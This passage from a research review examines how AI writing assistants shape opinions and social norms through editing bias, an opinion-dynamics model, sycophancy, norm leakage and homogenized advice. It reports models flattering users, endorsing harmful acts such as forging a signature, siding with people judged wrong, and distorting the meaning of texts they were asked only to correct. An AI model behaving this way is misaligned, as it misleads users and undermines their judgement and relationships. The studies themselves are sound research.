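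The scores come from software and were not checked by human readers, so the classifiers could be mistaking a polished style for a favourable opinion. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, the measured bias moved in the expected direction, most clearly for Clinton and Trump, so the scores do reflect opinion to some extent. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found related changes by another method. They asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models altered the meaning and sometimes the conclusion. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for such cars because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits, but the corrected version said the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

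Developers have to test an assistant's edits to find these biases, because a model's stated opinions only partly predict them. Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models write a statement on each topic and compared its score with the bias of their edits. The correlation was 0.41, which means that stated opinions accounted for about 17% of the variation in editing bias. The models wrote favourable statements about atheism, for example, but made other people's posts about it less favourable.

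### One guideline on X

An assistant can also explain a message to its reader. X has an "Explain this post" button, which readers can use to get background on a post from Grok, the platform's model. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the instructions X had published for this feature to query Grok about 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. They collected five explanations of each post, with three claims per explanation, and had another model classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

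For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the claims backed the post, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For posts opposing abortion, more than half backed the post and only 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated answers about the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post if it opposed abortion (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

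X's instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, which the researchers removed one at a time. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to say something unpopular.) Including this guideline widened the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it there was no statistically clear bias in either direction. None of the other three had a comparable effect.

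The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have foreseen how it would affect explanations of posts about abortion. A reader who presses the button has no reason to suspect this effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues think current EU law probably permits such a bias. However, the audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016, and ran through Grok's programming interface rather than on the site. It also measured only what Grok wrote, not what readers came to believe.

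### The AI as an invisible neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a bias of a few points in each message affects opinions as people keep responding to one another's edited messages. It extends a standard model of opinion change that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990, in which people repeatedly average their own starting opinion with the opinions they see.

In the simplest version, everyone is equally stubborn. Stubbornness, λ, is the weight people keep on their starting opinion, and the remaining 1 − λ goes to what their neighbours in the network appear to think. Without AI, neighbours appear to think what they do think. With AI, an opinion *x* reaches others as

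*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν.

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion its edits leave unchanged, and *m* is the share of the original opinion that remains after each edit. If *m* is 0.9, each edit moves the message a tenth of the way towards ν.

Suppose people rate whether a two-day wait for a reply is acceptable, from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Everyone starts at 0.4, slightly against, and has a stubbornness of 0.2. The AI makes messages more relaxed, with a neutral point of 0.8 and *m* = 0.9. Its first edit turns 0.4 into 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44, a shift of 0.04.

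Everyone then updates. Their new opinion is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.44, or 0.432. The next round of messages starts from 0.432 and the AI edits it to about 0.469, which moves opinions to 0.455, and so on. Each round adds less than the one before. Multiplying out the weights shows why opinions keep moving at first:

new opinion = 0.2 × (starting opinion) + 0.72 × (neighbours' real opinion) + 0.08 × 0.8.

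The last term has the same form as the influence of one more neighbour with a weight of 0.08 and an opinion fixed at 0.8. For this reason, Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI, which is the same for everyone, an "invisible neighbor".

Opinions stop moving when the new opinion equals the old. If *x* is that value, then *x* = 0.08 + 0.72*x* + 0.064, which gives *x* = 0.144 / 0.28, or about 0.514. Without the AI, the population would have stayed at 0.4. It has moved by about 0.114, nearly three times the effect of one edit, and gone from slightly against the two-day wait to slightly in favour.

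In general, the long-run shift is the effect of one edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (1 − *m*(1 − λ)).

The same formula gives the shift in the average when people start with different opinions, if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The multiplier exceeds 1 only if *m*(1 − λ) > λ, which for *m* = 0.9 means a stubbornness below about 0.47. At a stubbornness of 0.5, the population in the example would move by only 0.036, slightly less than a single edit moves a message. Edits are therefore amplified only if people give considerable weight to what others appear to think.

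### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on networks of real connections from Twitter (about 81,000 users and 1.8 million links), Facebook and Google Plus. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits on each topic. They varied stubbornness from person to person and applied the edits only to a fixed share of users. The users' opinions and the way they responded to each other were simulated.

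In one set of simulation runs on abortion, 40% of users initially leaned in favour and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, average opinion stayed on the "against" side, but it became more favourable as the share of users with edited posts grew. Average opinion shifted more on topics where the editing bias was larger. When 60% of users adopted the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average bias from one round of edits. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

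The figure of 8.9 is a ratio, so it can be high even when opinions move very little. In the worked example, making the edits ten times lighter (*m* = 0.99) would raise the multiplier from 2.9 to 3.8, but opinions would move by only about 0.015.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The formula assumes that the AI edits every message. If it edited a random half of them, the population in the worked example would move by about 0.067 instead of 0.114, so halving the use of AI would remove less than half of the effect. Actual use is not random, though. In a variant of the simulations where people used the AI less as their opinions became stronger, the average opinion shifted further towards the AI's side.

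Writers also have to accept the edits. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues and then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI version only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. They had less at stake than someone writing to a manager or a friend, so they may have accepted the AI's wording more readily. In a related study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 12 of the 55 people who had access to an AI refused to let it write any of their essay.

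The model also assumes that readers take an edited message at face value. Röttger and colleagues recruited 10,017 readers, who largely did. They didn't know AI was involved, and they rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI-assisted versions. Other readers trusted the AI-assisted writers with slightly more money in a game, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' own opinions 1.4 points further than human ones. Both effects were larger where the AI had changed the impression of the writer more.

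This supports the direction of the model's assumption, but perhaps not its strength. In the worked example, one round of messages moves everyone by 3.2 points out of 100. The experiment measured something different, persuasion towards whichever side a paragraph took, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a stubbornness of 0.2 makes people in the model too easy to influence. No one measured whether the effects of many messages add up.

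The spread of complaints about ChatGPT-like prose suggests that readers who suspect AI might discount what they read. If they mentally removed half of the AI's shift, the long-run effect would again be 0.067. But they would need to know which way the AI had shifted the message, and they can't work that out just from suspecting that AI was used.

Another difficulty is that the formula pulls every opinion towards a single point, whereas the British writers seemed more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on AI for an essay on whether money leads to happiness were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than people who wrote alone. The heavy users had chosen to rely on it, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The three studies also used different tasks and measures, and an assistant could plausibly strengthen a clear opinion while blurring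 a vague one. The direction of the bias matters because, if edits made both sides of a debate equally more extreme, an evenly divided population would keep the same average opinion but appear more divided than it is.

The model also keeps the AI and the network fixed, so the AI is never retrained on the posts it has altered, and people never gain or lose contacts because of how an edited message sounded. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* argues that mediation can bring people with different opinions into contact. It also cites a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues in which small groups were less divided after an AI combined their views into shared statements. These tools could therefore reduce hostility in a population while also connecting more of its members, which would let an editing bias spread further.

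### From opinions to norms

Tsirtsis and colleagues model private opinions, the second step of the scale, but a norm depends on what people believe about others, so the model may understate the effect on norms. At the end of the worked example, people hold an opinion of 0.514 but read messages that express 0.543, so everyone thinks the others are more relaxed about late replies than they are. This mild case of pluralistic ignorance doesn't require anyone to be persuaded, since completely stubborn people would stay at 0.4 and still read messages at 0.44. If they follow the norm only because they think others expect it, some of them may stop following it.

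None of these studies measured what readers thought most people believed or approved of, so this step remains an inference. Researchers could test it by showing people either edited or unedited messages and asking how most of the senders would feel about a two-day wait.

AI editing can also soften the disapproval in a message. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem friendlier, less angry and less disgusted, by about four points each. If the same happens to complaints between colleagues, people who break a norm will hear less disapproval than others feel. The effect may not hold for all writing, since Abdulhai and colleagues found more negative words, as well as more positive ones, in essays that models had revised.

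The closest evidence on sanctioning comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers formally approve or disapprove of each other's work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference in 2026. Each paper had one review that detection software classed as human and one it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They also focused less on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at scale. Reviewers who have an AI write their reviews may be more lenient anyway, so the AI may not explain the whole difference. Researchers who submit papers still receive these reviews as their colleagues' judgement of what good work looks like.

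## Approval, refusal and habits learned in repeated conversations

Most of what people say to an assistant never reaches anyone else, but these private exchanges could still affect norms. An assistant can approve or disapprove of what its user does, as a friend would. Users may also get into the habit of talking to the assistant in a certain way and then talk to people the same way.

### When an assistant disapproves

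Leibo and colleagues use the term "bidirectional sanctioning" for people and machines expressing approval and disapproval to each other. People already sanction assistants by rating answers, complaining or walking away, and developers can train models on those reactions. An assistant can sanction a user by explaining what language is appropriate, chiding someone who asks how to bully a friend, refusing a request, or sending the user a private thumbs-down. Leibo and colleagues think children could plausibly learn how to behave from an artificial teacher that corrected them. They add that assistants already sanction adults by often pushing back on requests and trying to educate users who didn't ask for it.

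Assistants also judge people who aren't in the conversation. Suppose a user complains that a colleague took four days to reply, and the assistant calls the delay inconsiderate. The user learns that four days is too long without being sanctioned herself, much as she might from office gossip. Leibo and colleagues expect such judgements to influence a culture's sense of what is appropriate if enough people read them, but they offer no measurements.

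A refusal is harder to interpret. If the user asks for a cutting message to the slow colleague and the assistant declines, she may conclude that most people would find the message cruel, or she may attribute the refusal to the company's legal caution or a faulty filter and learn nothing about other people. An assistant that says "most people would find this harsh after four days" gives her a normative expectation directly, whether or not it is accurate.

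Users may also not care about a machine's disapproval. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* used a game in which a third party, human or bot, could punish a player who failed to share. Players who followed the norms of sharing and punishing gained more trust when participants saw a consensus behind those norms. Making the consensus clearer could increase this gain in groups that included bots. The study measured trust, not whether anyone behaved better after a rebuke. Still, it suggests that an assistant's disapproval will matter more to users when they believe other people share it, so assistants may reinforce existing norms more easily than they create new ones.

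### What users learn from silence

An assistant may also shape its user's norms by not objecting to bad behaviour. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who sends extremist jokes to a companion chatbot, perhaps just to see how it reacts. The user may learn that such jokes are tolerated if the chatbot doesn't object, and may conclude that they are normal in their community if it jokes back. Leibo and colleagues draw on a journalist's account of a man who swapped racist memes with a friend to shock him and apparently came to mean them within six months. They argue that a chatbot that mirrors its user could have played the friend's part, but this is speculation from a single case.

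*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often took "neutral" replies about their conduct in a conflict as mild endorsement. An assistant that tries to stay out of such questions may therefore come across as taking the user's side.

In 2017, journalists reported that Alexa, Siri and other voice assistants responded coyly to insults and sexual demands. The companies then made the replies firmer. In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) accept that a submissive reply can make abuse seem normal, especially when other people are in the room. But they point out that the companies don't publish users' conversations, so outsiders can't tell how common the insults were or how many were jokes.

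### Bringing habits back from the machine

People tend to bring human manners to computers. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that people now also carry habits learned in conversation with AI into their dealings with each other, which they call norm leakage. A chatbot answers a blunt command as readily as a courteous request and never takes offence, so users never have to make amends. Someone who gives blunt commands many times a day might start to speak that way to colleagues, or become impatient with colleagues who expect more courtesy.

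People are blunt with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted 250,000 conversations by the user's tone and found that 81.5% were blunt, meaning terse commands with nothing to soften them, 11.6% were neutral, 5.6% polite and 0.9% rude. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that politeness also declines during a conversation with AI, and does so faster than between people. These findings support the first half of the argument, that people practise a curt style with AI. They don't show whether people then use it on each other, which several experiments have tested in different ways.

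### Experiments on carry-over

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 people in total. Participants worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photo. The researchers introduced the partner either as an AI or as a person called Alex, but it was always GPT-4, with slightly different instructions for each role. Participants then rated a caption that they believed another participant, Taylor, had written.

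Participants who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor 0.24 standard deviations lower in the first experiment. In the second, the difference was 0.24 when Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when only the researchers would. With a difference of this size, a random person from the AI group would give a lower rating than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Separate judges found the captions from the two conditions equally funny, so participants had not simply seen better jokes from the AI.

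The experiment is weaker evidence for the spread of curtness than it may seem. Participants were more demanding towards the supposed AI, but not significantly less polite to it. In the first experiment they also explained their ratings to Taylor, but the main results cover only the ratings, not the tone of the explanations. No group rated Taylor's caption without a prior conversation, so working with "Alex" might have made people more generous, rather than the AI making them harsher.

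*How Human is AI?* (2026) comes closer to measuring how people write to each other. Participants first used ChatGPT. Some blamed it for poor work, and others encouraged it to feel proud. They then wrote, without AI, to a subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test. Emails from those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than those from participants who had encouraged it (average scores of 2.21 and 1.38). But the experiment was small, with about 150 people across four groups, and a bad mood could produce the same result without any change in habits.

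In a larger study of cooperation, *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed was either a bot or a human. The partner was always a simple program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or copied the participant's previous move ("tit for tat"). Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

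The label and the program's behaviour both had lasting effects. In the first experiment, believing the earlier partner was a bot cut the odds of cooperating with the real person by about half. However, these participants also suspected the real person was a bot, which might explain the drop. The researchers changed how they paired people in the second experiment, and the difference in suspicion disappeared, but the odds of cooperating were still 26% lower. If 60% of people would have cooperated after playing a human, about 53% would do so after playing a bot. Participants had reported less empathy for a partner labelled as a bot, and this accounted for part of the effect.

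A bot that always defected made people less cooperative over the later rounds with someone new, whereas one that always cooperated or played tit for tat made them more cooperative. In the second experiment, the benefit of tit for tat disappeared by the fifth round and the benefit of constant cooperation by the third. Cooperative habits learned with a bot can therefore carry over too, but in this experiment they faded sooner than the harm from a defector. The bots did not talk, so the findings apply to assistants only by analogy.

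*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with 2,425 participants, some of whom received an unfair allocation from an AI and others from a person. Those treated unfairly by the AI were later less willing to punish a person who behaved unfairly. People blamed the AI less than a person for the same unfairness, which seems to have weakened their wish to punish the next offender. The effect held even when the later encounter was in a different context.

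This result comes closest of any in these experiments to the fourth step of the scale, changed sanctioning, because punishing an unfair stranger is a standard way to enforce a norm. But a human had treated the comparison group unfairly, and their anger may explain some of the gap.

Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that machines with apparent feelings make real people seem less human. In their account, people attribute some mind to such a machine, though less than to a person, and then come to see other people as more like the machine. In the first of five main studies, 195 participants watched the same robot either dance or run an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms and tracking warehouse workers' movements. Their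 average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the other group.

In a second study, with 451 people, the dancing robot again made other people seem less human. But when the researchers described the robot as having X-ray and thermal vision, it made people seem more human, because it seemed so unlike them that it served as a contrast.

The experiments all suggest that experiences with machines can carry over into how people treat each other, but they don't identify a single cause. In the caption and cooperation experiments, people treated others worse after dealing with something they regarded as a mere machine. Kim and McGill found the same after people had watched a machine that seemed almost human. A developer who made an assistant colder to avoid the effect Kim and McGill found might worsen the effect found in the other experiments.

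### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Gu and colleagues think norm leakage will be stronger with an assistant that flatters its users. Assistants flatter partly because they are trained on human raters' choices between answers. Suppose a user asks whether she was right to snap at a slow colleague, and raters compare an answer that calls her frustration justified with an equally well-written one that suggests the colleague may have been ill. If raters choose the first even slightly more often, training rewards agreement. The model then agrees more in all its conversations, including those where the user is plainly in the wrong. This can happen without anyone intending it, although Cheng and colleagues note that developers have little reason to remove a trait that brings users back.

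Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Among answers that took a position, they counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The models did so 48% more often on average, and even the least sycophantic one was far above the human rate, according to The Decoder. One person asked whether it had been acceptable to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

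The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the community had ruled against the writer, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the percentages may not describe current assistants. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine frontier models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Giving a model information about the user made it more emotionally aligned with them, but the effect on its independence of judgement depended on the model's role. An assistant that remembers its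 user could therefore become more affirming over time even if the underlying model stayed the same.

### What affirmation does to an apology

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In each, some participants got replies that affirmed their conduct in a conflict and others got replies that disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower the affirmed group scored than the other group on seven-point scales.

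| What participants did | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a conflict and read a warm or neutral-sounding reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined a conflict and read a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller but still present for real conflicts, where people already had views of their own. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which half of the affirmed group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. This may be partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

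These figures compare affirmation with criticism, but do not compare either with saying nothing. Some of the gap may come from critical replies making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been.

In the second experiment, participants trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but these replies changed their judgement and their willingness to make amends as much as replies they attributed to a person. An assistant's approval can therefore influence people who don't regard it as a member of their community, at least when they have asked for its opinion.

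The experiments measured private opinions, intentions and written apologies. None asked whether participants thought other people would expect an apology, so they don't show that a norm changed. If assistants affirm whoever is asking, they may not push the norm in any one direction. They would tell the colleague who replied after four days that he had been busy and owed no apology, and tell the colleague who waited that she deserved one. Both would think the norm supported them, and their next exchange could go badly even though neither had changed their mind about how soon people should reply.

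Longer exposure to sycophantic AI seems to make people less satisfied with each other's company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. By the end, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to go to it for personal advice as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

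This fits Gu and colleagues' suggestion that people who are used to a compliant partner will find ordinary human resistance frustrating. But someone can be less satisfied with their friends without treating them differently, so the study doesn't establish norm leakage either.

### Why the habits may stay apart

People routinely speak differently to different listeners, and being brief with a machine may affect how they talk to each other no more than typing fragments into a search engine does. *Talking Past the Machine* cites evidence that people use softer language with human partners and a more direct, authoritative style with AI. In a study that Lima and Morisseau describe, people insulted a chatbot called Jabberwacky more often and more aggressively than they would a person, but they seemed to know that their words did no harm.

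When someone is rude to both machines and people, the machines may not be the cause. Lima and Morisseau cite research showing that people who abused robots were also more abusive on Twitter. The researchers attributed this to antisocial tendencies that these people already had. Gu and colleagues discuss a four-week trial in which heavier chatbot users reported socializing less with other people. The cause is unclear here too, because the trial had no group without AI, and people with little company may have used the chatbot more.

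Messaging apps made people brief well before chatbots became common, so a general decline in greetings and pleasantries at work would be weak evidence that assistants caused it. Some users may even practise patience with an assistant. According to research reviewed in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), people more often describe themselves as polite towards more advanced AI, and models adapt their replies to the user's politeness. If assistants respond politely to polite users, they could reinforce politeness, much as tit-for-tat bots encouraged cooperation.

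Dealing with a machine can probably affect how people treat the next person they meet, but only slightly and for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that it changes manners in general. The evidence on sycophancy is stronger because it covers something people use assistants for, and because the effect appeared in conflicts from their own lives.

### Assistants that set polite limits

Gu and colleagues propose that assistants should stay neutral rather than servile when users give blunt commands, and respond calmly but firmly to demeaning ones. They also propose that an assistant should say when a request is uncivil, remain respectful without flattering anyone, and make clear when the user is dealing with a machine, especially when a human takes over. They don't claim that politeness towards AI matters for its own sake. Leibo and colleagues similarly suggest that companion chatbots should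 be willing to rebuke users lightly, for instance by pointing out that a remark could hurt someone, though they worry that users might not accept this as legitimate.

In 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released an Alexa feature that answers sexist insults by explaining why they are sexist. Lima and Morisseau expect some rebukes like these to backfire, because people who feel that a device is controlling them may do more of what they were rebuked for, a response psychologists call reactance. They don't have a direct test of this with assistants, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it always happens. Participants whose conduct the AI criticized were less sure they were right and apologized more often than those whose conduct it affirmed.

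However, that AI was defending an absent person, not itself. Users may be more receptive when an assistant says "your colleague may feel hurt" than when it complains about how they are speaking to it. An assistant that criticizes users would still have to compete with more flattering products, since participants trusted the critical AI less and were less inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues therefore want regulators to require sycophancy tests before release, and developers to train models for more than immediate satisfaction.

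Reminding users that they are talking to a machine is also an uncertain remedy. Kim and McGill's results support it, and LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) recommends that companies stress how AI differs from people and tell customers when they have reached a human. But participants in the caption and cooperation experiments saw clear labels for both partners, and their behaviour still carried over. Tey and colleagues suggest a pause between using an AI and making an important judgement about a person, but this would help only if the effect wears off quickly, and nobody has yet tested whether it does.

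### What a long-term study would have to show

A convincing study of norm leakage would randomly assign people to different assistants for several months. One group could use an assistant that obeys and flatters, another could use one that sets polite limits, and a third could use none, as far as that is practical. Without random assignment, researchers could not tell whether AI had made people curt or curt people had chosen to use more AI. Varying how much people use the assistant would also help, since a real effect should generally grow with use.

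The study would need about 270 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, as in the caption experiment. If the effect were half as large in everyday life, the study would need about 1,090 per group, and more to allow for dropouts.

Researchers should measure outcomes in messages that participants write to other people without AI. For example, they could look at how participants follow up when a reply is late, and ask the recipients, who wouldn't know which assistant the sender had used, how considerate the message seemed. Participants would also say how soon they think most colleagues expect an answer and how they themselves would react to someone who took four days. If their messages became curter but these answers stayed the same, that would mean their habits had changed but the norm had not.

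Finally, the researchers would have to check participants' manners again some weeks after they stopped using the assigned assistant. They should also track participants' colleagues who had not taken part, because a habit can become a norm only if those colleagues come to expect the new manners too.

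## The same advice given to many people

If millions of people ask an assistant how to follow up when a reply is late and get much the same answer, they may all start following up in the same way. This would be an example of homogenization, a fall in the variety of expression, opinion or conduct across a population, although researchers use the word for four different things.

| Kind | What is alike | In the case of a late reply |
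|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One model's answers to the same request | A model asked 50 times nearly always suggests a friendly reminder |
| Agreement between models | Different models' answers | Rival assistants suggest the same reminder |
| Convergence of texts | What users write | Reminders from different people start to sound the same |
| Convergence of conduct | What users do | People who used to phone or wait now send reminders |

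Evidence for one kind of uniformity doesn't establish the others. Rival assistants could give the same advice without anyone following it, and people could send identical reminders while disagreeing about when to send them.

### Better for each person, less varied for the group

Good advice can also make people more alike. Suppose 100 people have each waited four days for a colleague's answer. Without advice, 40 send a reminder, 30 phone, 20 keep waiting and 10 go to the colleague's manager. Reminders get an answer that day 70% of the time, phone calls 60%, going to the manager 50% and waiting 40%, so 59 people get an answer. If an assistant persuades everyone to send a reminder, 70 people get an answer. Everyone who switched improved their chances, but the probability that two people picked at random act differently falls from about 70% to zero.

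The group also stops learning which method works where. Suppose that in one department people ignore email and phone calls work 90% of the time, but the overall average for calls doesn't show this. While some people were phoning, others could notice that it worked. Once everyone sends reminders, nobody finds out, and an assistant that has only the averages will keep recommending the worse method for that department.

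### How similar the models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 real requests with no single right answer, collecting 50 answers per model to each request. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

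Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but that baseline is too low because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so they don't show how much more people would have varied.

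Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, the best-known example from the original study. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. They could reliably get more varied answers by changing the prompt, though most users won't do that when they want help with an email.

### Users' texts become more alike

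There is better evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analysed more than 880,000 texts. The study measured how much the complexity of writing varied among Reddit stories, among local news articles and among computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined in all three groups, although in the abstracts it had already been falling and then fell faster. Greater use of AI predicted later declines for the stories and abstracts but not for the news, where something else may have been responsible.

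To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50%, except when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, which increased it. A 50% reduction in variance brings a typical text about 29% closer to the average. All three models are now old, so current assistants may have a different effect.

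An automatic similarity score indicated that the rewritten texts kept their meaning, but such a score could miss reversals like the one Abdulhai and colleagues found in the essay on self-driving cars. Rewriting also made software less accurate at guessing writers' age, personality and politics, and more likely to mistake Republicans for Democrats. Human readers may rely on similar cues about the writer when they decide how to take a message. For instance, someone might excuse a blunt email from a person who is clearly new to English, but take offence if an assistant has made the English fluent and left the bluntness.

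### Whose habits people converge on

Convergence can also favour one culture's habits. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without help, while others saw GPT-4o's suggestions as they typed. Its most common suggestions included pizza and Christmas.

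On average, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task and Americans 19%, but the Indians had to modify suggestions in slightly more of their tasks. With AI, the Indians wrote more like Americans and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. The leave request is the task closest to involving a social norm, because the writer has to judge how much explanation an employee owes a boss. The AI's most common suggestions for this task were stock phrases such as "finds you well". The study measured only the writing, the first step of the scale, so it can't show whether participants changed their ideas about what they owed a boss.

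The models' answers also lean toward similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression. For example, someone struggling with a loss might prefer an answer about the support of their faith or one about giving themselves time to heal.

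People within each country differed widely in their preferences. The researchers put the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a related review that found models put less weight on tradition, authority and community than many non-Western cultures do.

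Training on human preferences may not correct this lean. Raters usually choose between a few model-written answers, and if none of them mentions faith, their choices can't show that some raters would have preferred one that did. Only 15% of sets of four answers generated in the usual way included a traditional one. The figure rose to 60% when Zhang and colleagues asked for four answers representing diverse values, so the models could express traditional values but rarely did by default.

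### Advice on breakups and moral dilemmas

Models mostly agree on clear moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on 100 scenarios, and all five reached the same verdict on 79. The rest were mostly cases that philosophers also dispute, such as torturing a prisoner to find a ticking bomb. But people agree on clear cases too. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with one another on 91% of moral judgements, and human annotators agreed with one another on 88%.

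Earlier work cited in *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found less agreement on everyday dilemmas. The paper itself compares four inexpensive models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. It scores how strongly the wording favours leaving a partner, from 0 to 1. The comments scored 0.58, DeepSeek's model 0.40 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano 0.22. On 153 posts, many about controlling or unfaithful partners, at least 70% of comments favoured leaving. For those posts, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57.

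The models differed on whether to advise leaving, but all of them hedged more than the forum's commenters and used more of the language of therapy. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter told her to start planning her exit, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

More capable models also stick to one approach. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to 1,280 Reddit posts into five approaches, including constructive challenge, neutral practical help and supportive reassurance. Reassurance accounted for 46% of the human replies but at least 91% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of approaches, which ranges from 1 (always the same approach) to 5 (all five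 used equally), was 3.87 for human advisers and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

Training seems to produce much of this uniformity. In Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, reassurance rose from 27% of replies in the base model to 74% in the finished assistant.

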